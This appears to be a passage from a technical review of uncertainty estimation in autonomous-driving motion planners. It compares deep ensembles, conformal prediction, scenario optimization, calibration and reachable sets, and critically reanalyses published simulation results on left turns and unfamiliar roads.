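Researchers disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty an ensemble can measure. *Position* separates several sources of it. One is bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging over many datasets and training runs. Another is data uncertainty, how much a prediction would change with a different dataset from the same source. A third is procedural uncertainty, how much it would change with another training run on the same data. The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement measures only procedural uncertainty.

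*Position* demonstrates this on an artificial problem with a known answer. The true curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and varies smoothly on the right. The networks failed to learn the oscillations but largely agreed with one another in that region, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose instead, because the networks treated their own error as noise. The predictions of 200 networks, ten trained on each of twenty datasets, also varied more than those of a ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset.

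This mislabelling matters for the 2023 planner by Zhou and colleagues, which averages over the possible futures within each member and takes the worst case only across members. If ignorance appears as noise within each member, the planner averages over it instead of guarding against it.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* makes a more radical criticism. It shows that some uncertainty cannot be removed by collecting more data of the usual kind, and it proves that ensemble disagreement can shrink to zero while that uncertainty remains. The proof applies to models trained across many related problems until they reach the best possible prediction. In the paper's experiments, disagreement fell about a thousandfold while the real uncertainty stayed constant.

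A deep ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset is closer to the paper's other case, a simple model that fits its data exactly. In that case, the members disagree because of randomness left over from their starting weights. The variance between members grows with the square of the scale of those weights, which engineers choose, so doubling the scale quadruples the variance even though the data are the same.

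*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* gives a more favourable result. The paper reweighted each training set many times at random and trained an ensemble on each version to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training run. The data effect was 11 percent as large as the training effect on small photographs, 30 percent on a much larger photo collection, 37 percent on news articles, and 66 percent on skin images, which had only 900 training examples. Ordinary ensembles also ranked the test cases in nearly the same order as the training effect.

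These findings do not conflict with the criticism in *Position*, because they compare two sources of variance and do not address bias. The proofs assume that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the truth exactly. All four tasks are classification tasks. The gap in the estimate was widest for the smallest dataset, which is most like a rare driving scene.

Ensemble disagreement may also fail to rise in unfamiliar situations. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) compared familiar and unfamiliar inputs on which a single network was equally uncertain, and found that disagreement was no higher on the unfamiliar ones. It should have been higher if it measured ignorance. Recorded driving data allow a more direct test for trajectory predictors.

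### Guarantees from sampled cases

The scenario approach, a theory from control engineering, attaches a guarantee to the worst of several sampled cases. Calafiore and Campi (2005) set out an early version in *Uncertain convex programs*. The engineer draws *m* cases at random, finds the decision that minimizes an objective while remaining acceptable in all of them, and then bounds how often that decision will fail in a new case. Campi and Garatti later found the exact distribution of the failure rate for one class of problems in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*.

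O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, restate these results and link them to conformal prediction. If the decision consists of *d* numbers, the average failure rate is at most *d*/(*m* + 1). For a single number, such as how many seconds to wait, the bound is 1/(*m* + 1), the same as in the worst-of-n calculation.

The theory also bounds the chance of an unlucky sample. If the decision is a single number based on m cases, the chance that its failure rate exceeds ε is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. With five cases, the average failure rate is at most 17 percent, but the chance that the decision fails more than a third of the time can be as high as 13 percent. Being 99 percent sure of a failure rate below 5 percent requires 90 cases, or 130 if the decision consists of two numbers.

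Engineers usually handle an odd ensemble member by ignoring extreme cases, and the scenario approach also shows how much this weakens the guarantee. If the engineer discards the *r* most demanding cases by a prescribed procedure, the bound on the average failure rate becomes (*r* + *d*)/(*m* + 1). With five cases (*m* = 5) and one number to choose (*d* = 1), discarding one case doubles the bound from one in six to one in three.

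The standard guarantee requires a convex problem, meaning that any blend of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. A left turn isn't convex, because turning well before the oncoming car arrives or well after it passes is safe, but turning halfway between those times causes a crash. The planner can get around this by first deciding to go after the oncoming car and then choosing only the delay. The best decision must also be unique, which a tie-breaking rule can ensure.

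The condition that the sampled cases be independent draws from the distribution that will produce the next case is harder to satisfy. Five ensemble members are independent draws from the networks that training could produce, so the theory gives a guarantee about a sixth network trained in the same way, but not about the driver. That sixth network would forecast an earlier arrival than all five others one time in six.

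A guarantee about how drivers behave requires a sample of drivers. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes controllers in which each case is a sampled sequence of disturbances over the planning period. For a left turn, the equivalent would be 90 recordings of oncoming drivers in the same situation, and those recordings don't exist for rare situations.

### Conformal prediction

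Conformal prediction applies the same counting argument to forecasting errors. Suppose an engineer has a finished predictor and 99 recorded scenes that were not used to train it. For each scene, the engineer measures how far the oncoming car was from its forecast position after three seconds. To cover 90 percent of new scenes, the engineer uses the 90th smallest error, say 5 metres, as the margin around future forecasts.

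When the new scene's error is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, so the chance of a miss is 10 percent. In general, for *m* calibration errors and an acceptable miss rate δ, the margin is the error with rank (1 − δ)(*m* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Using the largest of the 99 errors as the margin would cover 99 percent of new scenes. With fewer than nine calibration errors, no finite margin guarantees 90 percent coverage.

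O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that choosing the margin in this way is a scenario problem with one number to choose and the largest errors discarded. Their result also shows that the 10 percent miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 errors in each set, the true miss rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it will usually be between 4 and 16 percent.

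The guarantee holds however bad the predictor is, because a poor one gets a wide margin. It requires the new scene to be exchangeable with the calibration scenes. Even then, the 90 percent is an average over all scenes, so it isn't guaranteed for rare situations. A predictor could miss in every rare scene with little effect on its overall miss rate.

The ego vehicle's behaviour can also break exchangeability. Prashar (2024) points out in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* that current training data mostly show orderly driving with little interaction. Once the ego vehicle starts to pull out, other drivers respond, so their movements no longer come from the distribution that produced the calibration errors.

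Robust versions of conformal prediction allow for a limited shift. The engineer bounds how far the new distribution may be from the calibration distribution, usually using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The method widens the margin to cover every shift within that bound. If the margin is the largest of the 99 errors, the chance of a miss stays at or below 10 percent for any KL divergence up to about 0.14. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by roughly half a standard deviation gives a KL divergence of that size.

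Prashar's planner uses ordinary margins until a test shows that another car is behaving unlike those in the calibration data. It then switches to a robust margin for that car and estimates the size of the shift from the calibration data, using a formula in which interaction grows stronger as the cars get closer. The guarantee therefore depends on this estimate being large enough, and there is no data to check that in a kind of scene nobody has recorded.

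A single margin around a single forecast can also waste space. If a car may turn left or right, a region large enough to cover both turns also covers the road between them. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) presents a predictor that outputs several distinct possibilities, with a separate box around each. The method divides each calibration error by the noise predicted for that scene, so the boxes are smaller where the predicted noise is low. Their edges were one-half to one-third as long as those of standard conformal regions. The coverage guarantee still depends on exchangeability.

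### Calibrated predictors

Engineers can also try to calibrate the predictor's own probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if the real position falls inside its 90 percent region about 90 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

Cao, Chen and colleagues, in *CCTR*, checked four common driving predictors on 10,000 recorded scenarios and found all four overconfident overall, with regions too small to contain the stated percentage of outcomes. About 14 percent of individual predictions were underconfident, so widening every region by the same factor would make some forecasts worse. Calibration also tended to worsen at higher speeds and further into the future.

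Cao and colleagues trained an additional network to widen or narrow each forecast according to the scene. With a planner trained on human driving, the correction brought planned paths 34 to 38 percent closer to those of human drivers, depending on the predictor. The result is open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the car would have had fewer collisions.

More recently, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) tested calibration with a planner in control, although for a small robot among pedestrians. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, they argue that conformal prediction needs more data than many trajectory datasets can spare and doesn't improve the underlying forecasts. They change the training objective instead. If a predictor's normal distributions are right, its errors, scaled by the predicted spread, must follow a known distribution, and the new objective penalises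 any departure from it.

Replacing the old objective with the new one improved calibration in 15 of the 16 pairings of four predictors with four datasets. Collisions fell in ten pairings, rose in five and stayed the same in one. The largest drop was from 29 to 15 percent of scenarios, but one predictor's collision rate rose from 9 to 16 percent. Each dataset supplied only 44 to 108 scenarios, so some of these differences may be chance. The planner also kept a fixed distance of 0.4 metres from pedestrians, which protected it from some errors with either objective.

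Calibration did not transfer fully to unfamiliar places. The newest predictor's average calibration error was 0.056 when training and test data came from the same place, and 0.152 when the test place was left out of training. With the old objective, the errors were 0.109 and 0.196.

Another way to get a usable spread is to draw many forecasts from one network. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (Xue, Kam and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a faster method for diffusion models, which generate a forecast by gradually removing noise from a random start. The faster method trains an extra component to estimate the spread around each forecast in one pass, then adjusts the scale of that estimate on held-out data. For pedestrian forecasts, this method scored better than sets of 64, 128 and 256 samples.

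The sampled sets scored better as they grew, but adding samples does not add members to the ensemble that the worst-case rule uses. All 256 samples come from one trained network, so they describe aleatoric uncertainty as that network has learned it. More samples estimate the network's forecast more precisely, but they don't show whether another training run would have produced a different one.

### Reachable sets and fixed margins

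A planner can guard against everything that is physically possible instead of estimating what is likely. A car's reachable set is every position it could get to by a given time, within limits on acceleration, braking and steering.

Suppose an oncoming car is travelling at 14 metres per second and can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared or brake at 8. After one second it can be 10 to 16 metres further along the road. After three seconds the range is 12 to 60 metres, because the distance gained by accelerating grows with the square of the time.

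The left turn allows a direct comparison with the other methods. Suppose the ego vehicle needs three seconds to clear the oncoming lane. It may go only if the oncoming car is further away than the planner's estimate of the farthest that car could travel in that time. Suppose also that a single predictor forecasts 40 metres. The ensemble's forecasts come from the earlier deep-ensemble example, where the five members forecast 39 to 41 metres in the familiar scene and 28 to 45 in the unfamiliar one. The fixed and conformal margins are invented.

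| Method | Distance the oncoming car must exceed |
|---|---|
| Single forecast | 40 m |
| Single forecast with a fixed 2 m margin | 42 m |
| Worst of five members, familiar scene | 41 m |
| Worst of five members, unfamiliar scene | 45 m |
| Conformal margin of 5 m (90th of 99 errors) | 45 m |
| Robust conformal margin of 9 m (largest of 99 errors) | 49 m |
| Reachable set | 60 m |

The fixed margin is the simplest to compute but has no stated probability. The basic conformal margin is also the same in every scene, but the engineer sets it from measured errors and knows what coverage to expect. The ensemble is the only method in the table whose margin grows because the scene is unfamiliar. But if the oncoming driver had accelerated and covered 50 metres, only the reachable set would have kept the ego vehicle out of the way.

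Rare behaviour cannot invalidate a reachable set, because the set does not depend on training data. It still relies on the assumed physical limits and on the car's sensors having detected the other vehicle. A planner that uses one will wait for much larger gaps. Prashar notes that the approach often makes driving overcautious and, over longer periods, may leave the planner with no permitted path. A more refined version calculates the situations from which the two cars could still avoid a collision, given how both can move, but this often takes too much computation.

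*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that can ease the problem by accepting more risk for positions further in the future, where forecasts are less certain. It can then avoid an imminent collision and still find a long-term path. The physical guarantee no longer covers those later moments, and the planner depends on replanning before the vehicle reaches them.

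Engineers can also combine conformal prediction with an ensemble. They divide each calibration error by the spread of the members' forecasts in that scene, take the 90th smallest of the 99 ratios, and multiply it by the spread in the new scene to get the margin. The margin grows when the members disagree, and it keeps its 90 percent average coverage as long as the scenes are exchangeable. But if the members agree on a wrong forecast in a rare scene, the margin will be too narrow.

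## Simulated left turns with ensembles of one to twenty models

Adding members to an ensemble makes the worst-case rule more cautious, but testing is needed to find out how many collisions this prevents and how much it slows the car. Zhou and colleagues at Tsinghua University measured both for their 2022 and 2023 planners. In each study, a simulated car turned left across oncoming traffic, first with one model predicting what the other cars would do and then with more, up to ten in 2022 and twenty in 2023. The networks were small by present standards.

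### One junction and up to ten predictors

Zhou and colleagues ran the 2022 test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that calculates how each vehicle moves and controls the other cars with built-in rules. A random number of cars started from random positions with random intentions and crossed the junction regardless of traffic lights. Some situations came up often, but the recordings also had a long tail of rare ones.

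The predictors were graph neural networks trained on these recordings. Such networks treat each road user as a node and learn how the nodes affect one another. Zhou and colleagues then reconstructed the same driving cases and ran the planner in them, counting a planning attempt as safe if the plan did not lead to a collision. The average share of safe attempts was 98.09 percent with one predictor, 99.23 percent with two, 99.61 percent with five and 99.65 percent with ten. The table gives the percentage of unsafe attempts, which is easier to compare.

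| Members | Unsafe plans | Mean planned speed | Speed in the cases with most data | Error (ADE) of the closest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91% | 6.89 m/s | 6.38 m/s | baseline |
| 2 | 0.77% | 6.66 m/s | 6.35 m/s | 0.3% lower |
| 5 | 0.39% | 5.91 m/s | 6.33 m/s | 15% lower |
| 10 | 0.35% | 5.63 m/s | 6.27 m/s | 24% lower |

Adding a second predictor eliminated three-fifths of the unsafe plans and reduced speed by 3 percent. Going from two predictors to five halved the remaining unsafe plans but reduced speed by another 11 percent of the original speed. Going from five to ten prevented four more unsafe plans in every 10,000 and reduced speed by a further 4 percent.

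If the planner either drives as the single-predictor planner would or stands still, every loss of average speed comes from extra stops. The second predictor then causes about three extra stops for each unsafe plan it prevents. This ratio rises to about 29 for the third to fifth predictors and about 100 for the sixth to tenth. The real planner can also slow down without stopping, so these ratios are only a rough guide to how quickly the tradeoff between safety and speed worsens.

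Zhou and colleagues conclude that the planner is not overcautious in normal cases, which they define as the tenth of all cases with the most training data. Its speed in those cases was only 1.7 percent lower with ten predictors than with one. If every case counts equally in the overall average, speed in the other nine-tenths fell from about 6.95 to 5.56 m/s, or 20 percent. That group must include many situations that are neither common nor truly rare, but the published averages do not separate them from the rare ones, so the slowdown in these intermediate cases is unknown.

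Zhou and colleagues argue that more predictors help because a larger set of forecasts is more likely to include one close to what really happens. The last column of the table shows the error of the most accurate forecast in each ensemble, chosen after the event. This error does not follow safety closely. It was barely lower with two predictors than with one, yet unsafe plans fell by 60 percent. Between five and ten predictors it fell a good deal, but safety barely changed.

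Part of the mismatch may come from averaging, since a large improvement in a few dangerous cases would hardly change the mean error over all cases. A forecast can also be useful without being accurate. If the oncoming car will reach the conflict point in three seconds, a member that forecasts two and a half may prevent the turn just as well as one with an exact forecast.

Zhou and colleagues do not report the number of planning attempts or error bars. About 800 independent attempts at each ensemble size would distinguish 1.91 percent from 0.77 percent with 95 percent confidence. Distinguishing 0.39 percent from 0.35 percent would take about 180,000 attempts at each size, and more if many came from the same drive. The improvement from adding a second predictor is probably real, but the last improvement in the table could be due to chance.

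### Three hundred cases, fifty drives each

The 2023 study tested the dynamically conservative planner (DCP), which uses an ensemble of models of how traffic moves from one time step to the next. Each model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons that takes the four nearest road users as input. Unlike the 2022 predictors, each model was trained on its own random resample of the data.

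This time Zhou and colleagues controlled the long tail directly by limiting how many training drives the planner could collect in each of 300 generated starting situations at a left turn. The other cars started at least five metres apart, moving at up to 20 km/h and heading left or right. One situation had 218 training drives, another had 17, and some had none. In testing, the planner drove each situation 50 times, for a total of 15,000 drives per ensemble size. The other cars reacted to the ego vehicle according to the simulator's driving rules. A drive ended when the ego vehicle completed the turn, collided or stood still for a long time.

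| Planner | Drives with a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.43% | 4.95 m/s |
| Two models | 0.8% | 4.57 m/s |
| Five models | 0 | 3.95 m/s |
| Ten models | 0 | 3.40 m/s |
| Fifteen models | 0 | 3.21 m/s |
| Twenty models | 0 | 3.19 m/s |
| Reachable set | 0 | 1.02 m/s |

These collision rates are shares of whole drives, so they can't be compared directly with the 2022 figures for planning attempts, but the pattern is similar. The second model prevented about three-quarters of the collisions and reduced speed by 8 percent. By the same crude conversion, that is again about three stops for each collision prevented, compared with about 16 for the third to fifth models. The fifteen models after the fifth slowed the car by another 19 percent, and no collisions remained for them to prevent.

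Zhou and colleagues consider five models sufficient in this test and find little change in performance above ten. These 300 cases can't show whether the extra models would have prevented some rarer kind of crash.

The five-model planner was slower than the single-model planner mainly in unfamiliar cases, which Zhou and colleagues call long-tail cases. It averaged 1.57 m/s in these cases, against 4.56 m/s for the single-model planner, and in the riskiest ones it simply braked. In typical cases it averaged 4.95 m/s against 5.25 m/s. The single-model planner crashed in 6 percent of long-tail drives and had no collisions in typical cases.

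This contrast arises partly because Zhou and colleagues sort the cases by the planner's own worst-case score, not by the amount of training data. The score is low when the ensemble predicts danger, which is also when the planner slows down, so the planner was bound to look slow in the cases labelled long-tail.

The published averages are also inconsistent with one another. If long-tail cases made up a fixed share of the 300, each set of averages should imply the same share. The single-model planner's collision figures imply 57 percent, but the speeds imply 43 percent for the single model, 30 percent for the five-model ensemble and 89 percent for the reachable-set planner. The car probably did slow down much more in unfamiliar cases, since the gap between 4.95 and 1.57 m/s is wide, but the exact values deserve little weight.

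### Safer, or only slower?

The ensemble may have reduced collisions by making the planner drive more slowly rather than by accounting for unfamiliar scenes. The 2022 study cannot separate these explanations, because it compares the ensemble only with a planner that used a single predictor and drove faster. A single predictor with a somewhat larger safety distance might have done as well as the ensemble of ten.

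Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this objection in their 2023 study by also testing planners with a fixed level of caution, which enlarge the space around every other car by an amount that grows with the forecast time. The most cautious of these planners avoids the other cars' entire reachable sets. Among the fixed-caution planners, a larger margin always led to fewer collisions and lower speed. The five-model ensemble, like the reachable-set planner, had no collisions, but it drove almost four times as fast.

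Zhou and colleagues tabulate only the two extremes of the fixed-caution planners, the single model and the reachable set, and plot the rest, but the extremes allow a rough check. A planner that chose between them at random before each drive, with the odds set to give an average speed of 4.57 m/s, would crash in about 3.1 percent of drives. The two-model ensemble crashed in 0.8 percent at the same speed, so its caution is much better targeted than random caution. A well-chosen fixed margin should also beat the random planner, so the ensemble's real advantage is smaller than this comparison suggests.

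Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested whether driving slower would give the same benefit as their braking rule, a control missing from the 2022 study. Their system, also tested in CARLA, draws 128 possible plans from a single network and brakes when the plans differ too much in speed. On the LAV benchmark, the braking rule lowered collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre and raised the driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, from 76.4 to 78.1. Removing the rule and slowing the car by 1 km/h, the larger reduction tested, raised the score by a similar amount, though more drives ran out of time.

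The rule used by Wintel and colleagues increased timeouts from 0.04 to 0.07 per kilometre. They take this as a sign that it brakes in the right places, but the evidence for that is thin. On Longest6, a benchmark with denser traffic, the rule lowered collisions slightly, but the overall score fell. Their 128 plans come from one trained network, so the test covers braking on disagreement in general, not on disagreement between separately trained ensemble members.

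Slower driving can also cause collisions, because a car that crosses an oncoming lane at 5.6 m/s spends more time in it than one that crosses at 6.9 m/s. The worst-case rule helps at a left turn by making the car wait, and a uniformly slower turn would not have the same effect.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* tests planners in the nuPlan simulator with a roadside pedestrian who either runs across or walks slowly. The car should brake for the runner, but for the walker it should speed up slightly and pass before the pedestrian reaches its lane. A planner that used the worst of its sampled forecasts scored 91.9 out of 100 with the runner and 49.0 with the walker. A planner that used the average cost scored 59.2 with the runner and 100 with the walker. The score drops to zero for an at-fault collision or too little progress, so the 49.0 may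 reflect stalling as well as crashes.

### When a stationary car counts as safe

Zhou and colleagues describe the 2023 safety measure as a non-collision rate, but their formula counts the drives in which the car "can safely finish the task". A car that never sets off would therefore be safe by their description but a failure by their formula.

The results fit the first definition better. The reachable-set planner averaged 0.80 m/s in long-tail cases and braked or crept in most of the 300 cases. Under the second definition, it would have had to complete all 15,000 of its turns at that pace, even though the simulator ended any drive in which the car stood still for long. The five-model planner also braked in the riskiest cases, so some of its collision-free drives may have ended with the car still waiting. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many did.

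In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated junctions without traffic lights and recorded whether the car completed its route, broke a safety rule (by colliding, for example) or froze until time ran out. One version of their system used a fixed safety filter, which overrides any action that would bring the car too close to something. The full system relaxes or tightens that filter according to an ensemble's uncertainty. The table gives the results for left turns in dense traffic.

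| Version | Completed | Violation | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety filter | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| Filter adjusted by the ensemble | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

On violations alone, the fixed filter looks more than twice as safe. It earned that score by hardly ever crossing the junction.

### What zero collisions can establish

The 15,000 drives without a collision cover only 300 distinct situations, because the 50 drives in each case begin from the same one. If the planner would fail in 1 percent of the situations that the random generator can produce, a sample of 300 would include none of those failures about one time in twenty. The test therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the planner fails in less than about 1 percent of situations. If every drive were an independent test, the limit on the collision rate would be 0.02 percent. Showing that the planner fails in fewer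 than one in 10,000 situations would take about 30,000 distinct cases.

Fifty repetitions of a single case can also fail to reveal a crash risk. A car with a 5 percent chance of crashing on each drive would complete all fifty without crashing about one time in thirteen.

The collisions may have come from very few of the 300 cases. The single-model planner crashed in about 515 drives, which could have come from as few as 11 cases if it crashed every time in those. The two-model planner's 120 or so crashes could have come from three. The drop from 0.8 percent to zero may therefore depend on a handful of cases, and with a different set of 300, the smallest ensemble with no collisions might have had ten models instead of five.

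Random variation in training adds to the uncertainty, and neither Tsinghua study reports error bars or results from retrained ensembles. Wintel and colleagues found large variation in CARLA when they trained each version of their system three times and tested each trained copy nine times. On Longest6, driving scores ranged from 56.8 to 67.7. The standard deviation on the two benchmarks was about 4 to 6 points, much larger than the 1.7-point gain from their braking rule.

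The tests are also easier than real traffic. Both Tsinghua planners were tested on the kinds of situations they were trained on. Some of the 2023 cases had no training drives, but even those used the same generator, junction and rules for steering the other cars. A real driver might wave the ego vehicle through, look at a phone or panic. Both planners also took the positions and speeds of other cars as given, so the tests leave out camera and lidar errors.

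Testing on left turns favours caution, because the ego vehicle can usually wait at the line without obstructing traffic, and a false alarm only delays it. During a motorway merge, or once the car is halfway across the junction, stopping is dangerous, so a larger ensemble might cause collisions by stopping the car more often.

### Later studies

Few later studies vary the number of ensemble members in a driving planner. The closest to the Tsinghua work is by Li and colleagues at Tongji University, who tried ensembles of three to ten members. Going from three to five raised the share of completed routes and lowered violations. With seven or ten, the gains were marginal and some measures became worse, and they settled on five.

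Their members are critics, networks that estimate how well a drive will turn out if the car takes a given action. Each critic gives most weight to the bad outcomes it predicts, but the system averages the critics' estimates instead of taking the worst. Adding critics steadies the average without letting any one critic override the others, so a larger ensemble has no built-in tendency to make the car more cautious. The result supports five as a reasonable size for estimating uncertainty, but it doesn't test the drop in speed that Zhou and colleagues measured.

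Other recent work varies the number of futures sampled from one model. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) presents a planner that limits conditional value at risk (CVaR), which normally takes many samples to estimate. According to the paper, a small sample can be enough in driving, because a vehicle's possible trajectories are limited in number and concentrate in a few regions. That argument does not apply to the number of separately trained models in an ensemble.

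A planner can also vary its caution over the course of a plan. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) describes a planner that scores each path by the worst of several predicted futures for the first part of the plan, and by their probability-weighted average after that. The tests used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives.

| Worst-case scoring covers | Average collision rate | Average distance from the human driver's path |
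|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average throughout) | 0.17% | 0.88 m |
| First second | 0.07% | 0.71 m |
| First two seconds | 0.13% | 0.76 m |
| All three seconds | 0.19% | 0.86 m |

Worst-case scoring over the whole plan did no better than the plain average, and worst-case scoring over only the first second did best on both measures. The test is open-loop, so a collision means that the planned path overlaps another road user's recorded position, and the futures come from a single predictor. Still, the result suggests that a planner could use a larger ensemble and lose less speed if a single member's prediction could rule out a plan only over the next second or so. None of the studies described here tests that combination.

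### Computing cost

Both Tsinghua planners ran at ten cycles per second on a desktop computer with a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card released in 2017. The 2022 planner used ten predictors, and the 2023 planner used twenty smaller models. If the members of an ensemble run one after another, each predictor has at most 10 milliseconds per cycle and each 2023 model at most 5, including its collision checks or imagined drives.

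Zhou and colleagues did not try running the members in parallel, which would relax that limit. But a real car's computer also has to process camera, radar and lidar data, and its predictors are likely to be much larger than networks with 128 neurons per layer.

Li and colleagues at Tongji found that computing time and parameter count grew almost in proportion to the number of critics. With five critics on an RTX 4090, a much newer card, their whole decision step took 22 milliseconds on average and less than 60 at worst. The critics took about 41 percent of the average time. At that rate, going from five critics to twenty would add roughly 27 milliseconds. The average step would still take less than a tenth of a second, but the slowest ones might take longer.

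Sampling many plans from one network takes far less computation than running an ensemble. On the same type of card, Wintel and colleagues produced 128 plans at 29.0 frames per second and a single plan at 29.8, because the network interprets the scene once and then generates all the plans together. Separately trained ensemble members can avoid repeating the interpretation only if they share the part of the network that does it, in which case they also share its mistakes.

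### What caution costs other traffic

A car that waits for a larger gap also delays the cars behind it, and neither Tsinghua study measures this delay. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), most of them at Delft University, estimate the effect in *How Far Ahead Should Autonomous Vehicles Start Resolving Predicted Conflicts?* They trained a predictor on drone recordings of real traffic to estimate the probability that a car will be at each position at any moment up to three seconds ahead. They then calculated how much road each vehicle takes up if a self-driving car treats the whole region where another car might be as a solid obstacle.

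The region is small at first, because drivers are almost perfectly predictable for about a second, and then it grows quickly. Traffic flow therefore barely drops if self-driving cars respond to conflicts up to 1.5 seconds ahead, but it falls rapidly if they respond to conflicts further ahead. If they respond three seconds ahead, the calculated flow drops by 55 percent where paths cross and by 30 percent elsewhere. On motorways, responding 2.5 seconds ahead lowers capacity from about 2,400 to 1,750 vehicles per lane per hour.

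These calculations assume an extreme case in which every vehicle keeps the minimum space that the model prescribes. The effect is smaller in recorded traffic. The Delft group cites an analysis of junctions without traffic lights, where encounters between two human drivers corresponded to a flow of 663 vehicles per lane per hour, and encounters between a human and a self-driving car to 576, or 13 percent less. The group estimates that self-driving cars could close that gap by cutting the average sideways space they keep from 8.8 to 5.8 metres. They could also wait longer before reacting to a conflict.

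The Delft calculation covers only aleatoric uncertainty. Under the worst-case rule, each added ensemble member can also enlarge the blocked region. The resulting disruption to traffic should be small in a familiar scene and larger in an unfamiliar one, and it adds to the disruption that the Delft group calculated.

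## Simulated driving in unfamiliar places: worst case, average or fallback

The Tsinghua researchers trained and tested their planners at the same simulated left turn, so their results do not show how well the worst-case rule works on roads absent from the training data. Filos and colleagues tested this with robust imitative planning (RIP), in which each ensemble member scores the ego vehicle's possible paths by how closely they resemble expert driving.

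### Training in one town, testing on new road shapes

Filos and colleagues trained every model on recordings of the CARLA simulator's rule-based autopilot driving in a simulated town called Town01. They then tested the models on roads that Town01 lacks. The tests, called CARNOVEL, consist of seven routes with turns that are not right angles, four over hills, five through roundabouts and eleven in a set named BusyTown. The car drove each route ten times from random starting conditions. A drive counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation, so a car that stopped and never moved again failed.

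The table gives the share of successful drives and the spread that Filos and colleagues report. The single model is an earlier design that uses the same kind of network without an ensemble.

| Test | Single model | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns (70 drives) | 74.3 ± 11.3% | 68.6 ± 9.0% | 84.3 ± 14.2% | 87.1 ± 14.2% |
| Hills (40 drives) | 70.0 ± 10.5% | 75.0 ± 0.0% | 97.5 ± 7.9% | 87.5 ± 13.2% |
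| Roundabouts (50 drives) | 20.0 ± 9.4% | 6.0 ± 9.7% | 38.0 ± 6.3% | 42.0 ± 6.3% |
| BusyTown (110 drives) | 47.1 ± 14.5% | 50.9 ± 20.6% | 64.5 ± 23.3% | 62.7 ± 5.2% |

The new road shapes cause much of the difficulty. Filos and colleagues report that the single-model design, trained in Town01, almost perfectly solved an older CARLA test that took place in a different town. But it failed four times out of five on the roundabouts.

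Over all 270 drives, the average rule succeeded in 188, the worst-case rule in 186, the single model in about 142 and the best-case rule in 137. The best-case rule uses the same ensemble as the other two rules but judges each path by its highest score from any member, and it did no better than a single network. The improvement under the average and worst-case rules therefore comes from giving weight to the low scores, not simply from having more networks.

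The average and worst-case rules probably performed so similarly because RIP averages log-likelihoods, which means one very low score can decide the outcome under either rule.

The published spreads are also too wide to separate the two rules. Filos and colleagues label them standard errors, but they look like standard deviations between the ten rounds of driving. On the hills, nine rounds with four successes out of four and one round with three would give the printed mean of 97.5 percent and spread of 7.9 points, if the spread is a standard deviation. If so, the standard errors are about a third as large as the printed figures, and the 10-point gap on the hills is about two standard errors. The gaps in the other three tests are smaller.

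Even these smaller errors may make the comparison look more certain than it is. The roundabout figures are consistent with the car completing two of the five routes in nine rounds out of ten, under either rule. If it completed the same two each time, repeating the drives added little information, and the comparison depends on about five routes instead of fifty drives.

The worst-case rule did slightly better than the average rule on infractions per kilometre. It had 38 percent fewer on the unusual turns, 46 percent fewer in BusyTown and 21 percent fewer on the roundabouts. On the hills it had seven times as many, though both rates were low. The variation between rounds was often nearly as large as the rates.

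Filos and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore. The worst-case rule's paths ended on average 7.45 and 8.09 metres from where the recorded vehicle went, compared with 7.62 and 8.19 for the average rule and 8.22 and 8.91 for the single model. The benchmark's organisers chose the test recordings, so the scenes were new to the models but not necessarily unusual.

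### Average or maximum risk

RIP has no collision term, so the comparison might come out differently for a planner that forecasts other cars and charges a price for hitting them. Shao and colleagues built such a planner and separated three kinds of uncertainty in its forecasts:

- Short-term aleatoric uncertainty covers sensor noise and small random variations in how a car moves. The predictor represents it as a normal distribution around each forecast position.
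- Long-term aleatoric uncertainty covers the different manoeuvres a driver might choose. The predictor represents it as a weighted mixture of four normal distributions.
- Epistemic uncertainty appears as disagreement among five predictors, each trained on its own random resample of the data.

The planner calculates a risk for each manoeuvre under each ensemble member. It combines the risks over the manoeuvres first and then over the members, taking either the average or the maximum at each step.

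Shao and colleagues tested the planner on CommonRoad, a benchmark of recorded and simulated scenarios on motorways and at junctions, each with a goal that the car has to reach. They used 1,200 of their 2,000 scenarios for training and set aside 400 for testing. The published rates all fit a total of 384 test scenarios, so they can be converted into counts.

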